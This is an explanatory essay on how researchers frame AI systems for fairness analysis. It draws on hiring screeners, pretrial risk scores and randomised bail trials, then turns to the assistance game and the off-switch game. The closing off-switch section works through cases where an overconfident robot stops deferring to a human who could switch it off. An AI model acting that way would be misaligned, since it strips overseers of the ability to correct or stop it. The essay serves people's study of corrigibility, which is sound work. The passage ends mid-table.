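# Algorithmic, data and sociotechnical frames: where the boundary of an AI system is drawn in fairness and alignment research

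## What the three frames are and how to tell which one a claim uses

In machine learning research, a frame is the boundary researchers draw around the system they study. Someone studying a program that ranks job applicants may examine the program alone, the program and the records it learned from, or the program together with the recruiters who use it and the employer who hires. The choice determines what researchers can question and what they take as given, which limits the claims their results can support.

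In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) distinguished an algorithmic frame, a data frame and a sociotechnical frame. They wrote for fellow computer scientists who were trying to build "fair" models for courts and employers, and argued that almost all of this work drew the boundary of its subject too narrowly. Their main example was the risk score that a judge sees before deciding on bail. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) applies the argument to AI safety, among other fields. Anyone who defines the problem of alignment, the attempt to get AI systems to act on a stated target such as their operator's intentions, faces the same choice of boundary.

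### From the black box to the sociotechnical frame

Computer science students typically learn about abstraction on the first day of an introductory course. They are taught to treat a system as a black box, specifying its inputs, its outputs and how the two relate, while ignoring its inner workings and where the inputs come from. To use a sorting routine, for example, a programmer only needs to know that it takes a list and returns the same list in order. Machine learning depends heavily on abstraction. A bank and a personnel department can use the same classification algorithm because its designers left out anything specific to lending or hiring.

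An employer might use a résumé screener, a model that scores applications, to decide whom to interview. A model is, roughly, a program that has learned its behaviour from example records. Before any learning starts, someone has to choose a representation of each applicant (years of experience, degrees, keywords) and a label, which is the outcome the model learns to predict (for instance, whether the firm's recruiters invited that applicant in the past). In the *algorithmic frame*, researchers take both choices as given and judge the model by how its outputs relate to its inputs. They check whether the screener reproduces the labels in its training records and whether it also predicts them for new applicants from the same population.

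The algorithmic frame includes data, although its name leads some readers to think otherwise. The researcher trains and tests on records, but she doesn't ask whether a past interview invitation is a reliable sign of a good employee, or whether a gap in employment means the same thing for a parent as for anyone else. Selbst and colleagues add that the choice of features and labels is often accidental, determined by what data happened to be available.

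Within this frame, they write, fairness "cannot even be defined", because the goal is the model that best captures the relationship between representations and labels. If past recruiters turned away qualified women, a screener that turns them away too will score well, because the fault is in the labels, which nobody is examining.

The claim is partly true by definition. A programmer can count how often the screener selects women and how often men, provided that the records include gender. But singling out gender from the other columns, and asking whether the screener should reproduce the labels, means questioning the data, which on these definitions puts the study in a different frame. In practice, the claim still means that no accuracy figure, however high, counts as evidence of fairness.

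In the *data frame*, researchers bring the inputs, labels and outputs inside the boundary and question them directly. They also state a social goal as a formal measure. One of the simplest is demographic parity, which compares selection rates:

ratio = P(selected | woman) / P(selected | man)

A ratio of 1 means equal rates. By a common rule of thumb from US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guidelines, a ratio under 0.8 is a warning. Early work of this kind either made fairness one of the goals the model optimises or removed bias from the data before training.

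The measure only approximates the goal. Selbst and colleagues point out that in American law the 80 per cent guideline is the first step of a longer procedure. The employer may answer that the test was job-related and a business necessity, and the plaintiff may then show that the employer refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative. Computing a ratio on the screener's output can't settle those questions.

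In the *sociotechnical frame*, researchers also include the decisions of people and institutions around the model. For the screener, these people are the recruiter who reads the scores, the manager who conducts the interview, and perhaps the applicants who learn to write for the software. Fairness then concerns who gets the interview or the job.

### End-to-end properties and the framing trap

An end-to-end property is one claimed of everything inside a frame, from its first input to its final output. Examples are predictive accuracy in the algorithmic frame, the parity ratio in the data frame, and the fairness of the hiring process itself in the sociotechnical frame.

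It is a mistake to establish a property in one frame and assert it in a wider one. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men with the same qualifications apply, and the screener forwards 50 of each. The ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 1. A recruiter then invites 20 of the women and 30 of the men, so the ratio over the whole process is 20/30, or about 0.67. By the formula, the screener is fair but the hiring process is not. Selbst and colleagues call this mistake the *framing trap*, the failure to model the entire system over which a social criterion such as fairness is to hold. Certifying each part separately does not solve the problem. The teaching text *Science and Technology Studies* notes that components that seem fair in isolation do not automatically make a fair system.

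Selbst and colleagues name four other traps. The portability trap is moving a tool into a social setting it was not designed for. The formalism trap is treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a contested concept. The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it. The solutionism trap is assuming that the best remedy involves technology.

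The people who use a model's output can also make the result fairer. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied gender fairness at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and the first author's employer. Recruiters there search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for candidates to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, a recommender model has first shown them a list of candidates, which they may consult or skip. The study covers 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. It measures whether qualified women and men were selected at equal rates in the model's list alone, among candidates recruiters found by themselves, and among those recruiters reached after looking at the list. The model's list alone was the least fair of the three, and the combination of model and recruiter was the fairest.

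An auditor who examined only the recommender would have described it correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion about recruiting at Jobindex. It is harder to say how much the combination itself contributed to the result, because recruiters decided job by job whether to open the recommendations, often according to the industry and how difficult the job seemed. The two sets of jobs may therefore have differed from the start. Jobindex also does not know whom the employers hired, so its data can support claims about whom recruiters contacted, but not about who got the jobs.

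### How far to widen the boundary

Selbst and colleagues ask for a boundary around at least one technical element and one social element. The social element can be an institution, an organisational setting, a regulatory requirement or something a person might do. For the screener, a boundary around the model and the way recruiters act on its scores would qualify. They reject widening the boundary to the whole network of people and things that interact with a tool, because that would eliminate the benefits of abstraction, and they call designing for every social exigency impossible.

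The idea draws on the sociologist John Law, who used the phrase "heterogeneous engineering" for design that considers machines and people together. A mobile phone needs network operators, standards bodies and regulators to connect calls, even though it looks self-contained. A firm that designed phones without knowing about any of these would sell few.

The minimum alone gives little help in choosing which social element to include. Another of their recommendations, to identify the decision the fairness criterion applies to, gives better guidance. If the criterion concerns who gets an interview, the boundary has to include whoever sends the invitations but can leave out the payroll department.

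Widening the frame can also backfire when researchers know too little about a setting. The authors think approximations of such a setting are as likely to make things worse as better, and would prefer that researchers study it first or not build the tool. For researchers who cannot model people at all, they suggest the more modest practice of stating the contextual limits of a result. This still leaves plenty of room for narrow work. An engineer who claims only to report how well a screener predicts labels on new applications has not fallen into the framing trap.

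### Four questions for any claim

Researchers seldom announce their frame, and the labels have drifted since 2019. *Fairness Deconstructed* (2021), on algorithms in criminal justice, places discussion of accuracy and fairness alike inside the algorithmic frame, which is exactly where Selbst and colleagues hold that fairness has no definition. It is safer to go by what a study does. Four questions are enough to find out:

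1. Whose output is the claim about?
2. What may the study question or change?
3. What does it hold fixed?
4. What does it leave out?

The third and fourth are easy to confuse. Something held fixed is present in the study and affects the result, but nobody varies or doubts it. The labels in the algorithmic frame are an example. Something left out is absent from the study. A test of predictive accuracy, for example, leaves out the hiring manager. If a fixed element later changes, the result may no longer hold, whereas the study provides no evidence about an element that was left out.

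For the résumé screener, the answers might run as follows.

| | Algorithmic frame | Data frame | Sociotechnical frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose output? | The model's scores | The model's selections, compared across groups | The employer's invitations or hires |
| Open to question or change | The learning method and the model | Also the representations, labels and outputs | Also the decisions of recruiters and the firm's procedures |
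| Held fixed | Representations and labels | The pool of applicants and the formula chosen to stand for fairness | Employment law and the state of the labour market |
| Left out | Whether the labels are just; everyone who uses the scores | What recruiters do with the selections | Whatever lies beyond the chosen boundary, such as unequal schooling |

The last column depends on where the researcher stops. Someone else might well treat employment law as open to change.

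### Models and the systems built from them

Answering the first question requires care with the word "model", which companies and regulators use loosely. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between an AI model and an AI system ambiguous throughout. They propose definitions for present-day neural networks. A model consists of the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that determines how a computer uses them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these and any other components. An operator's standing instructions to a chatbot, and any database the software consults while answering, therefore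 belong to the system and not to the model. Engineers often use "scaffold" for the software around the model, including its instructions, tools, memory and filters.

Output filters, which check or alter what a model produces before the user sees it, show why the difference matters. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot for dangerous instructions and gets a refusal because a filter blocked the instructions the model had produced. The test supports a claim about the chatbot but not about the model, so a second company that licenses the same model without the filter cannot rely on the result.

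The line between model and system is not perfectly sharp, because some filters are hand-written rules while others contain trained parameters. Sun and colleagues answer "yes in some cases" when they ask whether filters belong to the model, but elsewhere they class filters as system-level components without qualification. Another of their tests may help. It treats trained parts as one model when they jointly produce a single inference and cannot produce it separately. By that standard, a trained filter that runs on its own looks more like a second model in the same system.

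A Shanghai court faced a dispute like this in September 2025. The two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app that ran on another company's language model, were accused of producing obscene material for profit. They argued that sexual content was an inherent capability of the model. The court looked instead at what the developers had done around the model, including changing its standing instructions and configuring its safety constraints, and convicted them. In the terms used here, the defence answered the first question with "the model's" and the court with "the system's".

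A system in this sense is still a technical object and does not include people such as recruiters or judges. A team that tests a finished product, including its filters, has moved beyond the model but has not necessarily adopted a sociotechnical frame. Older definitions also blurred this distinction. In a 2019 report, the OECD, the intergovernmental body whose wording underlies much AI regulation, allowed the parts of an AI system that sense and act to be human. On that reading, a bank employee who approves a loan after seeing a credit score may be a component of the AI. Sun and colleagues list this among the report's ambiguities.

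### Splitting the sociotechnical frame

The single sociotechnical frame of 2019 covers a recruiter's habits, a firm's complaints desk and the law on discrimination, though different people control them and different evidence bears on them. De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, therefore divide it into three. Their *operational* frame covers the tool in use and the person who supervises it. They describe the tool in use, in safety engineering terms, as a process and the person as a controller, who receives information about the process and sends corrections back. The *organisational* frame adds management, design work, complaint procedures and contracts with suppliers. The *institutional* frame covers the rules that shape all of this, from statutes to unwritten norms.

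Their algorithmic frame is wider than the one in the 2019 paper. It covers input data, labels and fairness criteria as well as software and hardware, so it includes all of the older data frame. A fairness audit of a screener's selections therefore belongs to the data frame in the 2019 paper but to the algorithmic frame in theirs.

De Troya and colleagues also argue that organisations, not just programmers, need abstraction. In a hospital or an employment office, each person passes on the minimum that the next one needs to do their part safely, and work would stop if everybody had to know everything. An explanation of a model's output is also an abstraction, one that a data scientist and a caseworker can both use. De Troya and colleagues object to *misabstractions*, which are representations that omit critical context and cause problems when people bring them back into the setting they were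 made for.

They tried the idea on a tender from the Dutch public employment service, UWV, which wanted software to match jobseekers with vacancies by their skills. Of the 17 tender documents, six dealt with system requirements. The researchers report one serious omission in each frame:

- Algorithmic: the tender promised better search results but set no measure of performance and no minimum standard.
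- Operational: caseworkers could send the supplier feedback on matches, but no requirement ensured that they could see why the system had made a match.
- Organisational: jobseekers had no specified way to complain about the system.
- Institutional: the tender cited privacy law and left out non-discrimination law.

The omissions make one another worse. A supplier that isn't required to test performance by group may deliver a matcher that works worse for some jobseekers. Caseworkers who cannot interpret the matches may not notice, and the supplier may assume they are satisfied because they haven't complained.

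All this is prediction, because the tender described software that nobody had yet built. De Troya and colleagues concede that UWV may have a working complaints desk and obey discrimination law, but they object that the supplier would not learn of either from the specification. The case is more useful as a test of the minimum remedy from 2019. The tender covered caseworkers and legal duties as well as software, so it had the required one technical and one social element, but on this analysis it still had a gap at every level. Asking the fourth question separately about the users, the organisation and the rules could reveal three of those gaps.

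## Pretrial risk scores and the judges who read them

After an arrest in the United States, a judge can usually release the defendant on a promise to return, require him to deposit money first (cash bail), or keep him in jail until trial. No court has found him guilty, so the common view is that he should stay out of jail unless his release carries a serious risk. Judges mainly consider the risk that he will miss a court date or commit a crime before trial.

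A pretrial risk score estimates those risks from the records of past defendants. Much of the best evidence concerns the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions use. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or gender. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for failure to appear in court, another for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. A local formula, the Decision Making Framework, then combines the scores with factors such as the county's resources and risk tolerance to produce a recommendation, which the judge may follow, adjust or ignore.

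### The bail decision in each frame

In the algorithmic frame, researchers ask how well a score predicts failure to appear. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues did this with New York City records in 2018. According to *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), they found that simple machine learning models predicted failure to appear better than judges did, and could have reduced both incarceration and racial disparities. Those reductions assume that courts would follow the model.

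Judges' decisions make even the accuracy of a risk score hard to measure. A court learns whether a defendant comes back only if it releases him, so the records have no outcomes for the people judges detained. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Any claim that a model would outperform judges therefore depends on an estimate of what the detained people would have done if released.

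In the data frame, researchers compare the tool's flags or errors across groups. The best-known dispute concerned COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates differed by race, and its maker, Northpointe, replied that it was equally accurate for each group.

Both sides in such a dispute can be right. Suppose that 60 per cent of the people a tool flags would miss court, and 20 per cent of those it doesn't flag, whichever group they belong to. In a group of 100 where 40 would miss court, the tool has to flag 50 people, including 20 of the 60 who would have come back, or a third. In another group of 100 where 30 would miss court, it has to flag 25, including 10 of the 70 who would have come back, or a seventh. Flagged people are equally likely to miss court in both groups, but people who would have come back are more than twice as likely to be flagged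 in the first. Selbst and colleagues point out that there is no mathematical way to choose between conflicting measures like these. They suggest that in criminal justice people may care most about equal false positives (flags on people who would have come back), because those keep people locked up.

The sociotechnical frame focuses on what the court does. The tool predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear, but the defendant experiences only the court's decision on release, bail or detention. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, ignore it, or depart from it more often for some defendants than for others. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* also cites evidence that some judges consistently impose stricter bail conditions than their colleagues in comparable cases, so the same score can lead to different results in neighbouring courtrooms.

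| | Algorithmic frame | Data frame | Sociotechnical frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose output? | The tool's predictions | The tool's flags and errors, compared across groups | The court's decisions to release, set bail or detain |
| Open to question or change | The prediction method | Also the inputs, the labels and the threshold for a flag | Also what judges see and how they respond to it |
| Held fixed | The court records and their definition of failure to appear | The chosen measure of fairness and the practices that led to the arrests | Bail law and the charges |
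| Left out | Differences between groups; the judge | The judge's response | Whatever lies past the chosen boundary, such as whether the defendant can pay |

### An invented example

Imagine a tool that flags 30 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B as high risk. Its designers can truthfully report equal flag rates. In group A, judges detain 90 per cent of the people with a flag and 10 per cent of those without. In group B, they detain 60 per cent and 5 per cent. The share of each group in jail is then:

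A: 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.27 + 0.07 = 34%

B: 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.18 + 0.035 = 21.5%

The gap in detention rates between the two groups is 12.5 percentage points, of which 9 come from people with a flag and 3.5 from people without one. Equal flag rates would have produced equal detention rates if judges had responded to flags the same way in both groups. The designers had no evidence on whether judges would do so, because their study did not include judges.

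These figures show that the detention rates can't be inferred from the flag rates. They don't prove that the judges are biased, because Group A might face more serious charges or have fewer ties to the community, and the law often requires judges to consider both.

Selbst and colleagues make the same point about thresholds. A vendor might promise that racial disparity will stay under a set percentage if the court uses the vendor's thresholds for low, medium and high risk. A judge who follows the tool only some of the time is in effect using different thresholds, and the promise may be much weaker for those. If she is also biased in choosing when to depart from the tool, the promise may not hold at all.

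A designer who knew the judges' habits could try to correct for them. If the tool flagged about 14 per cent of group A and still 30 per cent of group B, the court would detain 21.5 per cent of each. The court's decisions would then pass a test of equal rates that the tool's flags would fail. However, the correction works only while the judges' behaviour stays fixed. The people flagged in group A would now be a smaller and presumably riskier set, and judges who noticed would probably detain an even larger share of them.

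### How judges have used the scores

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed, but judges did not have to consult the scores until a reform in 2011. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the reform's effects, and The Intercept (2020) reported her main figures. The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, and by more among those with low or moderate scores. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she told the outlet. A comparison over time can't rule out other causes, but a study of only the first few months would have overstated the reform's lasting effect.

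The economist Alex Albright used Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013 to separate the effects of risk predictions and recommendations, which courts usually adopt together. The predictions that judges received stayed the same while the recommendations changed, so she could compare defendants with identical scores but different recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 50 per cent. Albright suggests that they give judges "cover", because a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime faces milder consequences if she followed official advice. An audit of the score alone would not have explained the increase in lenient decisions, because the score stayed the same.

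Albright also found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. This is a real case of the pattern in the invented example, although she measured the departures, not the full chain from flags to jail. The difference alone does not establish the judges' motives.

Virginia gives risk scores to judges at sentencing, after a conviction. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a policy brief on the two states, concluded that the effects of such tools depend crucially on how judges use them. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a 2026 paper on college admissions, summarises their fuller study of Virginia. Judges used the scores, giving longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. But they were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they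 used the scores less over time. The public safety gains that the designers had expected did not occur.

A judge can depart from a risk score and still be using it properly. A score at sentencing measures the chance of another crime, but Selbst and colleagues list at least seven reasons for punishment, only one of which is keeping dangerous people off the streets. A judge may fully accept the prediction and still be lenient because she thinks a 19-year-old deserves another chance.

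Judges elsewhere also often depart from recommendations. *Judging Risk*, a law review article, cites a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from pretrial services' release recommendations as much as 66 per cent of the time. One possible reason is concern for their professional standing. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines how judges' concerns about legitimacy affect their use of scores, and argues that a score that misrepresents risk can damage the standing of the official who relies on it.

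Whether a departure improves on the score depends on the judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), whose work the review *Man and machine* (2026) discusses, found that some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations when they used their discretion. The less successful judges were much more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although an address does little to predict misconduct before trial. The better judges seemed to choose more useful information from what they had. The review treats this explanation as suggestive because the study had only 62 judges. Still, modeling "the judge" is risky, since an average over all 62 might not describe many of them.

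### Randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah

Researchers can isolate the effect of a score by giving it to judges in some cases and withholding it in others. Dane County, Wisconsin, did so with the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation only for even-numbered cases. In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job or family.

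The interim analysis by Imai and colleagues, which covers 1,891 cases from the first year, found that the PSA had little overall effect on judges' decisions or defendants' later behavior. It found suggestive evidence that the PSA made judges more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky. If so, a tool that doesn't use gender widened an existing gap between men and women. The analysis found no substantial effect on racial differences.

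*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used a slightly updated version of the same data to test whether the PSA made decisions more accurate. It counted two decisions as errors, requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it and releasing without bail someone who would not have. Neither error rate can be calculated exactly, because nobody knows what the people who had to post bail would otherwise have done (the selective labels problem). The rates can still be compared between the two halves of the trial, because random assignment should give each half about the same share of people who would offend if released without bail. If judges with the PSA release fewer of these people without bail, they must be requiring bail from more of them.

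Seeing the PSA did not change the judges' error rate. The researchers also estimated that, for failure to appear and violent crime, simply following the PSA's recommendations would have been worse than leaving the judge to decide. The PSA would have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it. This seems to conflict with the New York result, where models outperformed judges. But the tools, courts and methods all differ, so a finding that algorithms outperform judges in one city can't be assumed to hold in another.

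The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), did find an effect on decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 58 per cent were released without cash bail when officials didn't see the PSA, and 45 per cent when they did. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. These changes were modest but statistically significant. Showing officials the PSA made no detectable difference to new crime (28 per cent of defendants with the PSA and 27 per cent without), missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

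*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a similar trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where the judge decided from a paper file without a hearing. In the control group, 52.7 per cent of all cases ended in cash bail although the PSA recommended release without it. The figure was 46.1 per cent when the judge saw the PSA. The table compares the Utah results with the interim ones from Wisconsin. Some of the percentages were calculated from the published counts.

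| | Dane County, Wisconsin | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommends release without cash bail | 64% | 65% |
| Judge releases without cash bail, PSA withheld | 74.8% | 18.3% |
| Judge releases without cash bail, PSA shown | 74.4% | 23.6% |
| Judge and PSA agree, PSA withheld | 69.9% | 42.3% |
| Judge and PSA agree, PSA shown | 75.5% | 48.3% |

The PSA was about equally lenient in both places, and in both it moved judges about six points towards its recommendations. In Utah the judges had been far harsher than the tool, so agreeing with it more often meant releasing more people. In Dane County they had been somewhat more lenient than the tool, and the changes in the two directions cancelled out, with 705 people released without cash bail in each half. Someone who looked only at that total would wrongly conclude that the judges had ignored the PSA. Predicting whether the PSA would slightly reduce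 the jail population or leave it unchanged would have required knowledge of the local judges as well as the tool.

The comparison is limited because the two states' recommendations came from different local formulas and their procedures differ. Bail decisions also don't always show whether a defendant was released. For example, immigration authorities may want to hold someone who doesn't have to post cash bail, and some people who do have to post it pay and leave the same day.

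Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations for why the changed decisions in Dane County did not change anything else. The first is that the PSA did not sort people well there. Defendants with high scores for failure to appear missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. The second is that bail barely affects behaviour. By their estimate, only about 5 per cent of defendants would misbehave if released on a promise but not if they had to post a small amount of bail. Because the decision made no difference to the outcome for everyone else, even a perfect score couldn't have helped much.

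If the second explanation is right, a boundary around the PSA and the judge is only wide enough to study who gets bail. This boundary meets Selbst and colleagues' minimum of one technical and one social element, but a claim about crime or missed hearings requires one that also includes the defendant and how he responds to bail.

The Utah paper develops this into a criticism of risk scores in general. A score predicts what a defendant will do if released without bail, but bail may affect two people with the same high score differently. It could keep one out of trouble and do nothing for the other, and it might make things worse for a third. Imai and colleagues therefore propose "triage" scores that take into account what would happen under each possible decision and how bad each result would be. When they applied the idea to the trial, the PSA looked better the more harm they assigned to cash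 bail itself, since in Utah the PSA made judges more lenient. Someone has to decide on ethical grounds how much harm to assign, and the score's accuracy doesn't reflect that choice.

There is strong evidence that judges change a tool's effect, but the evidence on whether this makes bail fairer between racial groups is mixed. Albright found that Kentucky judges departed from the tool's recommendations unequally across racial groups. The completed Dane County trial, which had the stronger design for measuring a tool's effect, found no change in racial fairness.

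### When fair components form an unfair whole

In the invented example, the judges responded differently to the same flag in different groups, so one component of the process was unequal from the start. The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento proved in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) that a combination of components can violate a definition of fairness even when each component satisfies it on its own.

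They worked mainly with a definition called individual fairness, which requires that similar people have similar chances. Formally, if d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the purpose at hand, their chances of an outcome may differ by at most that amount:

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Suppose two defendants are similar enough that their chances of detention may differ by no more than 0.10. A court uses two independent reviews and detains anyone who fails either. In each review, the first defendant has a 0.10 chance of failing and the second has a 0.20 chance, so each review satisfies the definition. The chance of failing at least one review is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 for the first defendant and 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 for the second. The difference is 0.17, so the court as a whole violates the definition.

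Two tools that each flag both groups at equal rates can also lead to unequal detention rates when a court combines them. Suppose each tool flags half of group A and half of group B, and the court detains only people flagged by both. If the tools flag the same half of group A but opposite halves of group B, the court detains half of group A and nobody in group B, even though its rule doesn't mention groups.

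Dwork and Ilvento also showed that components that look unfair can combine into a fair system. The corrected version of the invented tool above is a simple example, because it flags the groups at unequal rates but leads to equal detention rates.

Whether fair components combine into an unfair system depends on how they overlap, so testing them separately can't rule out a problem. Overlap is quite likely at a bail hearing, because the PSA is based largely on the defendant's criminal record, which the judge may well read herself. If she treats the score as independent information, she counts old convictions twice, which does the most harm to whichever group has longer records.

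### Is it a category error to call a tool fair?

Selbst and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than the evidence on judges requires. They hold that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, "not properties of the technical tools within", and that applying these terms to technology apart from its social context is a category error. A category error assigns a property to the wrong kind of thing, such as a weight to the number seven. If they are right, the sentence "this risk score is unfair to women" is neither true nor false unless it also specifies the court that uses the score.

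The philosopher Brian Hedden took the opposite starting point in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagined people split between two rooms, each person holding a coin with a known chance of landing heads. A predictor reads the chance for each coin and predicts heads if it is above one half. Hedden considers this predictor plainly fair, since nobody could predict better and it ignores which room a person is in.

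In a numerical version of the coin example, one room has ten coins with a 90 per cent chance of heads and ten with a 10 per cent chance. The other has ten with a 60 per cent chance and ten with a 40 per cent chance. The expected result in each room is ten heads and ten tails. The predictor wrongly predicts heads for about one of the ten coins that land tails in the first room, and about four of the ten in the second. Its error rates are therefore unequal even though the rooms have the same overall rate of heads. Hedden concludes that equal error rates, and most of the other statistical criteria in common use, are not necessary for fairness. The exception is calibration within groups, which requires a score of 60 per cent to mean a 60 per cent chance in every group.

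Hedden aimed this argument at the statistical criteria, but it also counts against Selbst and colleagues' claim. If we can recognise the coin predictor as fair, then it makes sense to call a predictor fair. It also seems to make sense to call one unfair if it adds 20 points to every coin in the second room. Selbst and colleagues could reply that such a predictor is merely inaccurate, and becomes unfair once someone acts on its predictions. This reply has some force, since nobody would care about a biased score that was never used. But many ordinary properties depend on what would happen if people used a thing. For example, a mushroom is poisonous even if nobody eats it, because it would harm someone who did.

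Fabian Beigang, also a philosopher, gives a more useful answer in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2022), where he separates the prediction from the decision that follows. Predictions aim at accuracy and are unfair when they contain systematic errors about a particular group. Decisions distribute benefits and burdens, and are unfair when the distribution conflicts with principles of justice. In his view, much of the confusion about algorithmic fairness comes from looking for a single criterion to cover both.

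The PSA fits this division well, but the tool contains both sides of it. Its scores are predictions, while the Decision Making Framework uses the county's own values to turn them into advice about who should have to post bail. Albright's results show that such advice influences judges separately from the scores. A county that checks only the scores for systematic errors therefore leaves the printed advice unexamined, along with the rest of what happens in the courtroom.

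Selbst and colleagues state the category-error claim too strongly. People can meaningfully call a risk score fair or unfair as a prediction if they name the measure and the population. The framing trap still applies, because a fair score does not establish that bail decisions are fair.

Even predictive fairness is harder to establish in a court than in Hedden's rooms, where the chance of heads is a fact about the coin and everyone agrees on what counts as heads. In the Utah trial, a defendant "failed to appear" if the court issued a warrant after he missed a required date, which covers both someone who fled the state and someone who couldn't get a lift. Selbst and colleagues ask whether failure to appear is in practice a proxy for being poor. If it is, a perfectly calibrated score may be predicting poverty equally well in every group.

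A county can still reject a score that is badly calibrated for one group without studying its judges. To tell defendants that its bail decisions are fair, it would need evidence from the hearings. Dane County assigned cases for two and a half years to learn how one score affected those hearings.

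## The assistance game and other statements of the alignment problem

Designers of pretrial risk scores usually leave the judge out of their models. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), by contrast, includes a person in its proposed definition of AI alignment, which is a game between a human and a robot. The robot tries to maximize the human's reward, although nobody has told it what she finds rewarding. Researchers now often call this the assistance game.

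The target of alignment here is one person's reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how much that person values it. Inverse reinforcement learning was already a method for inferring such functions from behaviour, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using it for alignment. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts her reward function will try to get coffee for itself, when it should help her get coffee. Second, the method assumes that she acts as if nobody were learning from her. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach the robot, and she would teach it better by stopping to explain the steps and point out the spare supplies.

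### How the game works

Formally, an assistance game has these parts:

M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of states of the world, and A_H and A_R are the sets of actions available to the human and the robot. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. R assigns a reward to each combination of state and actions, and depends on a parameter θ from the set Θ. P₀ gives the probability of each combination of starting state and θ, and γ determines how much less later rewards count than earlier ones.

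Only the human sees θ. The robot knows the probabilities in P₀ and has to infer θ from her actions. Both players receive the same reward, so both gain when she teaches and the robot learns, without anyone programming teaching or learning as a separate goal.

In one of the paper's examples, a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, they are worth 1.02, and a robot that takes her choice at face value makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, they are worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore gets more in total by making one of each, although those two items are worth slightly less to her than two staples.

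The 2016 version of the assistance game was hard to solve and assumed that the human was rational. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the rationality assumption. In the larger problems they could then solve, the human still chose actions that taught the robot, and the robot interpreted them as teaching.

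### What deference is worth

In *The Off-Switch Game*, the same group (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used the idea to study whether a robot would let someone switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. The model assigns switching off a value of 0.

Suppose the planned action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −15 with probability 0.4. The robot knows only these odds, while the human knows which case she is in.

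Act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0

Defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is worth more because the human's answer gives the robot information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always judges correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her.

This works only if her judgement is good. If she answered at random, waiting would be worth 0 in this example, the same as acting at once. If she judged correctly nine times in ten, it would be worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 15 = 4.8.

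A more confident robot may stop deferring to the human. If it puts the chance that the action is good at 0.9, acting at once appears to be worth 7.5, while waiting for someone who is right eight times in ten appears to be worth only 6.9. The researchers accept this consequence, giving the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the robot may be overconfident. If the true chance is still 0.6, acting is worth 0 to the human, while waiting is worth 3.6.

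Now suppose each action that goes ahead leaves other people worse off by 12, perhaps because the robot blocks their street. The human again judges perfectly, and the robot has the original odds.

| | Human | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0 | −12 | −12 |
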